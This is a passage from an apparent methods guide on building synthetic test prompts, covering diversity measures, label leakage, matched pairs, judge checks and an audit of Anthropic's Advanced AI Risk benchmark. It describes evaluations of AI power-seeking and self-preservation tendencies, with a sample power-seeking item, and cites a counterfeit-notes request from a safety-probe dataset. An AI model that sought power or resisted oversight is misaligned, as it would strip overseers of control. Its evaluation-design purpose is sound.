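The zero counts for near-copies are weak evidence of variety, because the program had already discarded ideas with a similarity above 0.85, and the team counted near-copies with the same threshold and embedding model. The cluster counts are unstable. Plain requests gave 2, 14 and 17 clusters in three runs, and when the team allowed smaller clusters, plain requests produced more clusters than the full method.

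Better evidence for changing the template between requests is that the generator produced fewer near-copies for the program to filter out. The share of near-copies fell from 15.5% to 8.1% for exam questions, and from 30.1% to 11.0% for packaging ideas written by Claude Haiku 4.5.

The probability limit seems to have contributed little. In the main packaging run, the program rejected 50 of 1,000 ideas, all as near-copies, so the limit removed nothing. The model had been told to aim below 0.10, and it simply gave every idea a score below that.

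The procedure costs about 50 to 60 cents per 1,000 ideas, so the pharmacy could afford to copy it, with two changes. The first would be to use a fixed list of topics instead of letting the generator name its own categories. It produced 707 different names for 950 ideas, which made the instruction to "fill the emptiest categories" almost meaningless. The second would be to change instructions such as "obey an extreme constraint", which suit brainstorming better than they suit ordinary customers' questions.

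### How Bloom varies its scenarios

Bloom's diversity setting is the share of tests that use a new scenario rather than a variation on an existing one. With 50 tests and a setting of 0.2, the generator writes ten scenarios and then four variations of each. A judge model that wasn't shown the setting rated whole sets of tests as more varied when the setting was higher.

In Petri Bloom, the evaluator instead chooses the number of scenarios and names the variations. "Noise" changes an unimportant detail, such as the user's name, and "emotional pressure" adds urgency or distress. The evaluator can also describe a new variation, such as a user who claims to be in authority. Five scenarios with two variations each make 15 tests, because the tool keeps the five originals.

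Variations answer a question that unrelated prompts can't. If the pharmacy's assistant refers a calm parent who asks about a double dose but answers a panicking one, the panic made the difference. The price is less information about everything else, because results within a group tend to agree. If *n* tests come in groups of *m*, and results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

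*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent tests. With *ρ* = 0.5, 50 tests in groups of five are worth about 17.

### Four measures of variety

Two common measures of variety are based only on wording. The type-token ratio is the number of different words in the set divided by the total number of words. Self-BLEU measures how many of each prompt's short word sequences, usually one to four words long, also occur in the rest of the set, averaged over all prompts. A high type-token ratio or a low Self-BLEU means more varied wording.

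The other two measures use embeddings. Mean embedding distance is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of prompts. The Vendi score, from *The Vendi Score* (2022), estimates how many distinct prompts the set really contains. To calculate it, a program puts the similarity of every pair of the *n* prompts in a table, *K*, with 1s on the diagonal because each prompt is identical to itself. It divides the table by *n* and finds the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1 and show how much of the table each independent pattern accounts for. Then

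Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The part in brackets, including the minus sign, is the entropy of the eigenvalues, which is highest when they are all equal. The score runs from 1, when all the prompts are identical, to *n*, when none resembles any other. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains that a set with a score of *v* is as varied as *v* completely dissimilar items.

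Take three prompts with these similarities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Can I take ibuprofen with food?" | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B: "Is it OK to have ibuprofen after a meal?" | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| C: "How do I store insulin on holiday?" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Dividing the table by 3 gives eigenvalues of 0.641, 0.326 and 0.033. Their entropy is 0.285 + 0.365 + 0.113, or about 0.76, and exp(0.76) is about 2.1. The three prompts therefore count as roughly two, as a reader would say. The mean embedding distance is (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 3, or 0.63. The type-token ratio is 20 different words out of 22, or 0.91, which suggests almost no repetition.

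### What the measures miss

Checks that compare words miss paraphrases, as prompts A and B show. The type-token ratio also falls as a set grows, because words like "take" and "my" repeat, so it is only useful for comparing sets of similar length.

Mean embedding distance can hide heavy repetition. A set with 200 copies of one question and 200 copies of an unrelated one has a mean distance of about 0.5, and so does a set of 400 different questions in which every pair has a similarity of 0.5. The Vendi score is 2 for the first set and about 40 for the second.

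Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding measures on sets of 10,000 items whose variety they controlled. They changed one property at a time: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread across them, or how different the categories were from one another. Mean distance is the most widely used measure, but several others did better on all three properties. Graph Entropy, which links the items in a network and measures the network's structure, did best overall. All the measures performed worse on real text than on simulated data, so a small difference in scores between two sets of prompts may not reflect a real difference in variety.

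Measured variety also depends on the embedding model. Lingo and Chhajer checked one set of packaging ideas for near-copies using two embedding models and the same threshold, and found 4.0% with one model and 0.8% with the other. Chen and colleagues found that common measures of variety ranked the same datasets differently, and that one measure scored data from 300,000 topics as less varied than data from 100,000.

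None of the four measures checks whether a prompt makes sense. A string of random words shares little with any real question, so adding it raises the score, which can favor weak generators. On everyday requests, the single model that did best on variety in Liu and colleagues' test was one of the smallest, with 1 billion parameters. It gave 42.6 distinct answers out of 50, compared with 27.8 for a model picked at random, but the average quality of its answers was lower (3.0 against 3.7). The evaluator should remove invalid prompts before measuring variety and report how many there were.

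Embeddings can also make different tests look the same. A question about giving ibuprofen to a two-year-old is nearly identical in wording to one about a two-month-old, but the second child is in far more danger. A filter that discards near-copies might delete one of them. At a similarity threshold of 0.80, Lingo and Chhajer's program kept 869 of 1,000 ideas, and at 0.90 it kept 994. The pharmacist should read some of the pairs on either side of a threshold before choosing it.

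### A grid of topics and labels

None of these measures compares the prompts with the situations that the assistant will face. To find gaps in coverage, the evaluator can count the prompts in each combination of topic and label. The figures here are invented:

| Topic | "Answer" | "Refer" |
|---|---|---|
| Pain relief | 88 | 41 |
| Colds and hay fever | 63 | 12 |
| Antibiotics | 31 | 38 |
| Children's medicines | 18 | 57 |
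| Pregnancy | 0 | 44 |
| Insulin and diabetes | 0 | 8 |
| Herbal remedies | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

The totals match what the pharmacy asked for, but four of the 14 cells are empty. One is empty on purpose, because the specification treats any question involving pregnancy as risky. The empty "answer" cell for insulin is a fault, because an assistant that referred every insulin message to the pharmacist, even a question about whether the shop sells needles, would get full marks on that row. The row's eight "refer" prompts are also too few to give a useful failure rate. The herbal row has no prompts, although St John's wort can interfere with several prescription medicines.

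The pharmacy can fill these gaps by sending the generator a separate request for each cell, with a minimum of perhaps 15 prompts. It should then recount the finished prompts in each cell, since a generator asked about insulin may still write about painkillers. A model can sort the prompts into cells if a person checks a sample.

Finer grids soon become impossible to fill. Adding five customer types and four writing styles turns 14 cells into 280, which leaves fewer than two prompts per cell. A more realistic goal is for each pair of values to occur together several times, so that worried parents appear under most topics and badly typed messages appear under both labels.

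A grid also can't show a topic that nobody listed. If nobody had listed herbal remedies, the table would have looked more complete than it does. The generator can suggest extra topics, but they will tend to be typical ones. Counter staff are a better source, because they have heard customers ask questions that nobody thought to list.

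## Correct labels and balanced classes

A grid of topics and labels is useful only if the labels are right. The evaluator can choose each label before the generator writes the prompt or add it afterwards, and the timing affects how balanced the set is and how easy the labels are to guess.

### Labelling before or after writing

Class-conditioned generation means naming the label in the template. The alternative is to ask for customers' questions without mentioning a label and label them later.

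The first method lets the evaluator decide how many prompts of each class to request. With the second, the balance depends on what the generator tends to write. If 8% of its questions are risky, a set of 400 will contain about 32 prompts in the "refer" class, and getting 200 would take about 2,500 prompts. But a generator that is given the label may write hints of it into the prompt, which is called label leakage.

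In *Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Li, Bonatti and colleagues (2024) found that the wording of a generated question could give away its answer. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 1,000 training examples for each of six tasks and trained a small classifier on them. One task imitated BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The template asked for a passage and then for a question whose answer had to be either true or false, as specified. Many questions contained words such as "only", "just" or "significant", which often implied that the answer was false. For example, one asked whether the Mars Exploration Rover mission "only" involved one rover, which a reader can guess without the passage.

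To repair the questions, the team had the model rephrase each one, without seeing its label, as if typing it into a search engine. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall, on real BoolQ questions. A classifier trained on 1,000 real examples scored 0.77.

| Template | Questions with give-away words | After rephrasing | Classifier's score | After rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
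| Topic from a list | 230 | 208 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| One example | 131 | 74 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Three examples | 90 | 30 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Five examples | 57 | 28 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| No topic or example | 11 | – | 0.71 | – |

The give-away words can't explain all of this. With topics, the score rose fourfold although the number of questions containing those words hardly fell. With three or five examples, that number fell by half or more, but the score got slightly worse. Rephrasing may have helped mainly by making the questions look more like real searches. Naming the label didn't always cause a leak either, since the plainest template named it and produced only 11 questions with give-away words.

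Rephrasing can also change the correct answer, so a rewritten prompt needs a new label. For example, removing "only" from the question about the rover might change the correct answer to true.

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, found stronger leaks in other models' writing. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B Chat and Mistral 7B the instructions that paid workers had followed for an older dataset. For each photo caption, the model wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. They then trained a classifier to label each sentence without the caption, a test known from *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). Guessing would be right a third of the time, but the classifier was right on 72% of the human-written sentences and between 86% and 96% of the models' sentences.

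Repetition was one cause. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in a set of about 134,000 pairs, nearly always in a false sentence. The template was probably another cause, because two of the words that identified Llama's "might be true" sentences also appeared in the template's example of that class.

A target doesn't learn from the prompts it is tested on, so leakage harms a test differently than it harms training. If most of the pharmacy's "refer" prompts contain "worried", "urgent" or "by accident", an assistant that refers every alarmed customer will score well, even if it would answer a calm question about a double dose instead of referring the customer.

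### Requested balance and actual balance

Equal requests don't guarantee equal classes. Suppose the pharmacy requests 200 prompts of each kind, and a pharmacist finds that 10% of the "refer" prompts and 25% of the "answer" prompts belong to the other class:

| Requested label | Really "answer" | Really "refer" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer" | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| "Refer" | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 170 | 230 | 400 |

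The true split is 230 to 170. An assistant that handled every message correctly would match the recorded label on 150 + 180 = 330 prompts and score 82.5%. It would also appear to refer a quarter of routine questions needlessly. A team that trusted this result might make the assistant less cautious and therefore more dangerous.

Error rates do differ this much between classes. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 sentences from each source by hand, 100 per class, including some from a fourth model, PaLM 2. The table gives the percentage of labels they agreed with.

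| Writer | All | Definitely true | Might be true | Definitely false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.7 | 87 | 95 | 96 |
| GPT-4 | 94.3 | 84 | 99 | 100 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 89.7 | 73 | 98 | 98 |
| Mistral 7B | 83.7 | 70 | 91 | 90 |
| PaLM 2 | 77.0 | 62 | 90 | 79 |

Every model did worst on the "definitely true" class. GPT-4's labels were about as accurate as people's, but its sentences leaked their labels much more than people's did, so accurate labels don't prevent leakage. These models date from 2023, but the 2025 models that Zheng and colleagues compared also differed widely in how many faulty questions they wrote.

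Some classes are very hard for a generator to write. In *JAPAGEN*, Fujii and Katsumata (2024) used GPT-3.5 to write training data for six Japanese tasks. The model struggled to write ungrammatical sentences, and one attempt was a grammatical sentence with a typing error. For a women's news category called "Peachy", it wrote about the airline Peach. An evaluator can find such failures by reading ten prompts from each class before requesting hundreds.

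The template can also affect how well a generator represents a rare class. *EPIC* (Kim, Kim and Choo, 2024) studied this for tables of records, such as patients with and without a disease. The generator produced better records for the rare class when asked for all classes together and shown equal numbers of examples from each, grouped by class. This made the classes more distinct, which helps when training a classifier but might make the labels easier to guess in a set of test messages.

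Once the labels are right, the pharmacy doesn't need an exact 200 to 200 split, because it can report a failure rate for each class. It should keep the 50 prompts that turned out to be risky even though the template asked for routine ones. Those 50 are less likely to contain alarm words, so they may be among the best tests in the set.

### When more variety means more wrong labels

Methods that make prompts more varied often make their labels less accurate. In *ZeroGen* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2022), a GPT-2 model wrote positive and negative film reviews. When it always took the most likely word, 99.7% of the reviews matched their labels, but they were highly repetitive, with a Self-BLEU of 0.92. When it sampled from a wide range of words, Self-BLEU fell to 0.15 and label accuracy to 82.5%. The classifier that measured accuracy agreed with only 92.4% of the labels on real reviews, so some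 of the apparent errors were probably the classifier's.

Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023), in *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, saw the same pattern with GPT-3 on eight tasks. They raised the temperature and also made the model less likely to reuse frequent words. Both methods increased variety but produced more wrong labels, especially suppressing frequent words. When another classifier corrected the labels of the most varied data, models trained on that data became 14.4 percentage points more accurate. For one task, about a fifth of a sample of texts didn't fit any of the labels, so whoever checks the labels needs to be able to reject a prompt.

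More variety doesn't always make labels less accurate. When Fujii and Katsumata added a word related to the task to each request for product reviews, Self-BLEU fell from 92% to 85% while label accuracy stayed at nearly 100%. But on a task with pairs of sentences and three possible labels, only 35% of the labels were right, about as many as random labels would get. Adding an example of each class raised this to 50% but made the text more repetitive. Again, a classifier trained on real data checked the labels, and it may have misclassified some of the unfamiliar text.

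The difference probably depends on where the variety comes from. A high temperature also affects the words that determine the label, while a new topic can add variety without changing the label. This gives the pharmacy another reason to get its variety from a list of topics and customers, and to use high temperatures sparingly.

Prompts whose labels are beyond doubt are often the easiest, so an evaluator who kept only those could avoid most errors but would lose many harder prompts. *Self-Guided Noise-Free Data Generation for Efficient Zero-Shot Learning* (2022) found that the most useful examples in its training data had slightly less accurate labels than average. The researchers suggest that examples with the surest labels may be redundant or too simple.

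### Matched pairs

Two prompts form a matched pair if they differ only in the detail that decides the label. One pharmacy customer might write "I've just had two paracetamol, is a glass of wine OK?" and another "I've just had twelve paracetamol, is a glass of wine OK?" The assistant should answer the first and refer the second. Length, tone and topic are the same in both, so the assistant can't use them to guess the label.

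Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, used this method to build 522,671 pairs of prompts. Claude rewrote harmful requests from public datasets in the words a real person might type, then wrote a harmless version of each that kept as many words as possible. In one pair, the harmful request was about which printer could produce passable "twenty pound" notes, and the harmless one was about "stage money" notes.

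Even then, some words began to appear more often in one kind of request. A program counted the words every 60 seconds while Claude was writing. When a word had appeared in only the harmful request in 30 more pairs than in only the harmless one, the program listed it for use in later harmless requests, and vice versa. By the end, "never" still had an imbalance of 13,896 pairs towards the harmful side. Editing about half of the one-sided pairs reduced this to 7,377. A model that checked the labels flagged 5.3% of the pairs, mostly because the harmful request was too mild or unclear. Wu and Wei kept these pairs, arguing that swapping a noun doesn't make a harmful request harmless. But a request that is too mild or unclear makes a poor test, so the pharmacy should have someone read any flagged pair.

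The pharmacy can count words too. If "twelve" appears only under "refer", the pharmacy can add a routine question that uses the word, such as "I've got twelve paracetamol left, can I use them after the date on the box?"

It should also count a pair as passed only when the assistant handles both messages correctly. An assistant that refers everyone gets half of the individual prompts right but passes no pairs. One that guesses at random passes about a quarter of the pairs.

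A harmless counterpart to a harmful request needs to resemble that request as well as carry the right label. For *Membrane* (2026), three people checked 100 generated counterparts to known harmful requests, and none was judged harmful by a majority. But the counterparts also didn't look harmful, with an average rating of 1.23 on a scale from 1 to 5. They are useful for checking that a system serves ordinary users, but would rarely catch one that reacts to alarming words.

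Some subjects need a third version. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) has sets of three prompts on the same task, one benign, one malicious and one "dual-use", which could serve either purpose. Human annotators agreed with the intended class for all the benign and malicious prompts and for 97.8% of the dual-use ones. These figures cover only the prompts that remained after several rounds of filtering, so the generator's error rate before filtering may have been higher.

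### Testing for leakage

An evaluator can test whether a set leaks its labels by training a small classifier to predict the label from features that should be irrelevant, such as a prompt's length. The result is usually an AUROC, the chance that the classifier scores a random "refer" prompt higher than a random "answer" prompt. An AUROC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than guessing, and 1 means it separates the classes perfectly.

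*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier to tell true answers from false ones by only six features, including the number of negative words, the rate of hedging words and the length. On TruthfulQA, which pairs a true and a false answer to each of 790 questions about common misconceptions, the classifier labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly without seeing the questions, mainly by counting negations, and had an AUROC of 0.715. The AUROC was 0.821 on MedHallu, a medical set with false answers written by a model, and 0.973 on HaluEval QA, largely because the false answers in HaluEval QA averaged 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3.

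The team repaired TruthfulQA by removing the 314 of its 790 pairs that contributed most to the leak, which lowered the AUROC to 0.528. A pharmacy that has a prompt generator can rewrite or replace leaking prompts instead of losing 40% of its set, as long as someone checks the new labels.

Wu and Wei ran a similar test with a classifier given the words in each text but not their order. On 14 public safety datasets, its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. This test is less specific because some words belong to the subject. Prompts about overdoses will mention quantities, for example, so a high score from words alone doesn't prove that the set is faulty. Similarly, Namjoo and colleagues note that negation is often a natural part of correcting a misconception. A high score from length or politeness is harder to explain by the subject.

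For its own test, the pharmacy can split the 400 prompts into five parts, train the classifier on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until it has tested every part. Both halves of a matched pair should stay in the same part. Otherwise the classifier may be tested on a prompt after training on its match. With 200 prompts in each class, an AUROC of up to about 0.56 could easily be due to chance. If the score is higher, the classifier's weights show which features to look at first.

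Prompts can also reveal who wrote them. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a simple classifier reading a language model's internal state identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, and this signal partly overlapped with the signal for malicious prompts. The pharmacy runs the same risk if pharmacists write the overdose prompts and a model writes the routine ones, because style alone would then separate the classes. The pharmacists and the model should each write prompts for both classes.

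Multiple-choice questions can leak the answer through its position. If the generator puts the right answer second in 45 of 100 four-option questions, a target that always picks the second option scores 45% instead of 25%. After someone has removed options such as "all of the above", a program should shuffle the rest so that each position is right equally often. Shuffling doesn't help if the right answer is always the longest or the most carefully worded. Namjoo and colleagues cite a small model that scored 83% on a version of TruthfulQA after being trained and tested on the answer options alone.

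### Borderline prompts and second opinions

Some prompts have no obvious label. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had six students relabel 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a public set of harmful and harmless requests. They chose prompts that an automatic classifier was unsure about. The students, who didn't see the original labels, disagreed with 27.5% of them. Their labels moved 15.2% of the prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe.

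More than a quarter of the labels changed, but the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so the share of harmful prompts rose by only about three percentage points. A set can therefore have the intended balance and still have many wrong labels.

The new labels were also open to dispute. The students' agreement with one another, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Training a classifier on explanations based on the new labels instead of the old ones raised the average F1 slightly, from 0.800 to 0.811. The team had picked difficult prompts, so the results are weak evidence of how common errors are among ordinary ones.

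Two pharmacists may disagree about a prompt because the specification is vague. If it says "a young child" without giving an age, they can't be expected to agree about a ten-year-old. The pharmacy should then set the age and relabel every prompt it affects. If the pharmacists still disagree, the pharmacy can put the prompt in a borderline group and report results for that group separately. Deleting all such prompts would make the test set easier than real use.

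Models can do part of this work, but their labels depend on what the instruction asks. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared model judges with human labels for 900 pairs of questions and answers. When the instruction asked about faithfulness, which usually means sticking to a source, the judges often marked correct answers as hallucinated. They generally agreed with people more when asked about factual correctness instead. Changing only the instruction's layout made no detectable difference, and a longer version didn't consistently help. The pharmacy should therefore give a model the specification's list of risks, since a general question like "Is this message dangerous?" leaves the model to apply its own standard.

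A second opinion on a label is most useful when it comes from a different kind of model. *Membrane* used two judges from unrelated model families to check the 220 prompts that people hadn't checked. The better judge matched the human verdict on 99% of the prompts that people had checked, but those were all harmless by majority vote, so this doesn't show that the judge would have recognised a harmful one. Asking one model five times adds less, because it tends to repeat its mistakes, and a generator that checks its own labels may be biased towards them.

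For a very large set, people can label a random sample to estimate the share of prompts in each class. According to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), this requires fewer assumptions than statistically correcting a model's repeated judgements. But the prompts outside the sample keep any wrong labels. The pharmacy has only 400 prompts, so it can check them all. Ferrao and colleagues' students took a median of 57 seconds per prompt, which included writing a sentence about the user's intent. At that pace, one pharmacist would need a little over six hours.

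### Why a balanced set cannot give precision

Even a balanced set with perfect labels can't show how often an alarm will be right in use. Suppose the pharmacy adds a detector for bad prompts, such as attempts to get a prescription medicine without a prescription. In tests, it catches 90% of the bad prompts and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. Its precision, the share of flagged prompts that are really bad, is

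precision = *cp* / (*cp* + *w*(1 − *p*))

where *c* is the share of bad prompts it catches, *w* is the share of good prompts it wrongly flags, and *p* is the share of all prompts that are bad.

| Share of prompts that are bad | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% |
| 5% | 48.6% |
| 1% | 15.4% |

The detector is the same in every row. If 1% of 10,000 messages are bad, it catches 90 of the 100 bad ones and also flags 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Staff would read 585 flagged messages to find the 90 bad ones.

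When bad prompts are rare, precision depends heavily on the false alarm rate, and 200 good prompts are too few to measure that rate well. Ten false alarms out of 200 is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%. If 1% of prompts are bad, precision would then range from 31% down to 10%. With 2,000 good prompts, that range would narrow to about 13% to 19%. The pharmacy should therefore test its detector on many more good prompts than bad ones.

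The label also has to describe the event that the detector is meant to catch. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) covers 41,944 pairs of prompts and replies from seven models. At least 93% of the replies to prompts labelled "malicious" were safe, and 8.5% of all the prompts drew a harmful reply from any of the models. When existing detectors had to identify harmful exchanges, at most half of their alarms were correct. Their precision was probably lower because harmful exchanges were rare and because many of the detectors had been built to recognise harmful prompts or to apply a different definition of harm.

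Before launch, the pharmacy doesn't know what share of its messages will be bad. It can still report the detector's catch rate and false-alarm rate separately, and calculate precision for several plausible shares.

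## Inspecting and filtering the generated questions

A set can have the right number of prompts under each label and still contain blank questions, stray code or answers with hints attached. A well-documented example is Advanced AI Risk, which Anthropic published in 2022 to test whether models had tendencies such as seeking power or wanting to survive. It has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories. People wrote about a third of them, and an early internal version of Claude wrote the rest, with spot checks by crowd workers. A team of AI safety researchers audited the set in 2024.

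### What the audit found

The target answers each question with a single letter. For example, one power-seeking question asks whether the model will ever be able to check its own code without human help. The target can choose to welcome human input or propose starting unaided checks today. Its score in a category is the share of questions on which it picks the answer that shows the tendency.

The human-written and model-written questions in a category should measure the same tendency, so a target model should score about the same on both. But the scores differed by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 points for Claude 3 Haiku. In the most extreme case, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

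The auditors found many faults when they read the model-written questions. Some answer options ended with a hint such as "PICK THIS" or "CORRECT", probably because the generator was imitating something in its training data. Others contained stray tags. Some records had answers but no question, while others contained several questions run together. Some questions appeared more than ten times. In the power-seeking and wealth-seeking categories, the whole answer key was inverted, so the harmless answer counted as the harmful one.

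The inverted key may explain Haiku's extreme result. With two options per question, an inverted key turns a true rate of 12% into 88%, and the audit doesn't mention correcting the key before making the comparison. If the key was still inverted, the real gap was 13 points instead of 63. But correcting that category would lower Haiku's average difference only from 23 points to about 20, so most of the difference must have other causes. Layout may be one of them. The human-written questions had a consistent format and always ended with "Answer:", while the model-written ones used various headings and never ended that way.

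### Why the faulty questions scored higher

The auditors also had GPT-4o mini rate every question from 1 to 10. The model-written questions averaged 8.1 and the human-written ones 7.2.

The model-written questions could score higher despite their faults because the judge rated each question separately, so a good question that appeared ten times got ten good scores. Rare faults also have little effect on an average. If 1% of the questions were blank and scored 1, they would lower an average of 8.1 by only 0.07. The scoring rules also favoured questions that described a realistic situation and offered a choice of actions. These could score 8 or more, while a question that simply asked what the model would prefer could score at most 7.

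The inverted keys are harder to reconcile with the high average, because the rules set a score of 3 for mislabelled answers. If two of 16 equally large categories had scored 3, the other 14 would have needed to average about 8.8 for the overall average to reach 8.1. Unless the auditors had already corrected the keys, the judge probably missed many of the inverted answers.

Two sets of questions can also both score highly but measure different things. Questions about running a company and questions about being supervised can both be good tests of power-seeking, but a target may answer them differently. The auditors found faults in the human-written questions too, some of which were confusing or unrealistic, so they didn't treat that set as the correct standard.

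### Repairing the questions

In 2022, the generator had written one question per request, and a second request had decided which answer showed the tendency. The auditors changed the procedure in several ways:

- They used a newer generator, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o.
- The generator wrote a short piece of reasoning before each question, explaining what the question would test.
- Each request asked for 40 questions with their answer keys, which reduced duplicates and cost.
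- A program added one of 15 variant instructions at random, such as setting the question in a historical period or addressing someone in a particular profession.
- The template included five examples, drawn at random from a pool that the auditors had written.
- The judge scored every question, and a program removed those that scored below 7.

The new questions averaged 8.1 before the last step, the same as the 2022 questions, and 8.5 after it. The newer generator and template on their own therefore did not raise the judge's average score, although the removal of rare faults might not show in an average this high.

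The auditors reduced the difference between targets' scores on human-written and model-written questions to 2 or 3 points, but only after a program extracted common topics, such as supervision and the appeal of power, from the human-written questions and added them to the template. The newer model alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement. The auditors left these topics out of the set they released to avoid copying the gaps in the human-written one, so the small difference doesn't apply to that set.

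They also compared the variety of the old and new questions using two embedding measures, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. Normalized Volume Ratio is based on the size of the smallest box that holds all the embeddings. Embedding Diversity Entropy measures how evenly the embeddings vary in different directions, using the same kind of entropy as the Vendi score. The first rose by 2.9% on average and the second fell by 1%, with gains in some categories and losses in others. The auditors advise caution with both measures. A single odd question can enlarge the box without making the rest of the set more varied.

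### Limit testing

The auditors devised another check, limit testing, to find questions that can't reveal a tendency. For example, they gave GPT-4o mini the definition of power-seeking and told it to answer as well as possible, then as badly as possible. A sound question should get different answers under the two instructions. One that gets the same answer both times is "brittle" and needs to be rewritten or discarded. Many of the questions that failed were confusing or mislabelled. The check should also expose an inverted answer key, because the model would score as harmful when told to behave well.

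The new questions allowed a wider range of scores than the 2022 questions in most categories. A good question can still produce a narrow range if a model refuses to give the worst answer, as some models, especially Claude models, did on questions about manipulation or misinformation. The auditors suggest including an answer that amounts to a refusal and telling the model that the questions are hypothetical. The wording of the instruction can also narrow the range. Automatically improving it widened the range by up to 35 percentage points in some categories.

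Limit testing also works only for tendencies, because telling a model to be as self-aware as possible won't teach it facts about its own design. Some self-awareness questions failed because the answer that showed no self-awareness claimed a human experience, such as enjoying spicy food, and the models would not choose it even when told to.

The pharmacy can adapt the method by giving a capable model its specification and asking for two replies to every prompt, one that follows the specification and one that breaks it. If the judge gives both replies the same verdict, the prompt, the label or the judge needs checking. A prompt that passes this test can separate good replies from bad ones, but customers might never send it.

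### Format checks and duplicates

An inspection should start with faults that a program can find, so that nobody spends time reading broken prompts. The program can look for empty fields, tags, unfilled template slots and words such as "hint" or "correct". For multiple-choice questions, it should also check that the answer key matches one of the options. *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found existing tests in which some keys pointed to options that didn't exist.

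Some of these faults arise when the generator doesn't follow the requested data format. Santillán Cooper and colleagues asked six models for ten borderline examples each. Mixtral Large broke the format four times, GPT-4o twice and Granite 3.3 once, while the other three never did. Ten attempts each are too few to rank the models, but the errors show why a program needs to check the output and retry failed requests.

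The next step is to remove duplicates, starting with exact copies and then checking pairs with similar embeddings. *Cookie-Bench* (2026), a test of models that build web pages, also removes duplicates before sending the requests to a judge, which avoids judging the same request twice.

### Reading a sample

People should read some of the prompts before generating the full set. Santillán Cooper and colleagues interviewed practitioners to inform the design of EvalAssist, the IBM tool that Do and colleagues later tested. The practitioners wanted to review three to five examples first and ask for more once the template worked. They also wanted an explanation of each label, control over length and style, and ambiguous or out-of-domain examples as well as clean ones.

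The finished tool lets users set the number of examples for each label and for borderline cases. In the later study, some users got mostly repetitive examples when they kept the same settings. A first batch of five can reveal a bad template but not this repetition, so the evaluator should check again after about 50 prompts. Generated cases also take longer to read than manual ones, because in that study they averaged 32 words, twice as many.

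The pharmacists can look for other faults while they check the labels on all 400 prompts. In a much larger set, people can read only a sample. If a fault affects 2% of the prompts, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of missing it, while a sample of 150 has only a 5% chance. Faults that affect a whole category are easier to find. Reading five questions from each of Anthropic's 16 categories, 80 in all, would probably have revealed the inverted keys.

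### Checking the judge against people

A judge can then score the prompts that people can't read, but the evaluator first needs to know which faults the judge catches. Overall accuracy can be misleading, as Moore and Diana (2026) show in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*. One automated tool checked 271 exam questions for 19 kinds of writing flaw and agreed with experts on 94.1% of its decisions. A program that always answered "no flaw" would have agreed with them on 93.1%, because flaws were rare.

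Moore and Diana's review also suggests that judges are better at spotting obvious faults than faults of content. In a study of dental exam questions, GPT-4 found all seven duplicates but only one of 23 off-topic questions. A judge for the pharmacy might reject a badly formatted prompt but accept one about a medicine that doesn't exist.

Precision (the share of flagged prompts that are faulty) and recall (the share of faulty prompts that the judge flags) are more useful than accuracy. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses patterns in models' answers to flag suspicious questions, and up to 84% of the flagged questions were clearly flawed. That figure doesn't measure how many flaws the method missed. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), automatic signals found only 22% to 44% of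 the questions that experts had marked as flawed, although there were just nine such questions among 373.

A strict threshold can catch more bad prompts but also discard many good ones. *DKL* (2026) had a judge rate questions about two books and kept only those that scored 10 out of 10. This removed about 71% of the questions that people considered badly formed, but it also cut the set from 2,694 questions to 1,867. Unless about 43% of the original questions were badly formed, the filter also removed good ones.

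To measure both error rates, the pharmacy can have a pharmacist read both accepted and flagged prompts without seeing the judge's scores. *Cookie-Bench* limits the damage from such errors by letting its judge reject a request automatically only for certain easily defined faults, such as contradictory requirements. If the request fails on some other point, an expert decides.

Asking a model to repair a flagged question may create new faults. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) had three models rewrite TruthfulQA questions. The share with at least two writing flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions had a new flaw. Judges counted the flaws, so some may have been false alarms. Even so, a repaired prompt should go through the whole inspection again, including the label check.

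### How filtering can distort the test

A judge may score a prompt low because it is faulty or because the judge can't see what makes it difficult. A customer's question about hay fever that mentions a pregnancy in passing may look wrongly labelled to a judge that overlooks the pregnancy. The following invented figures show what can happen when a filter removes many such prompts:

| Prompts | Before filtering | After filtering | Assistant's failure rate |
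|---|---|---|---|
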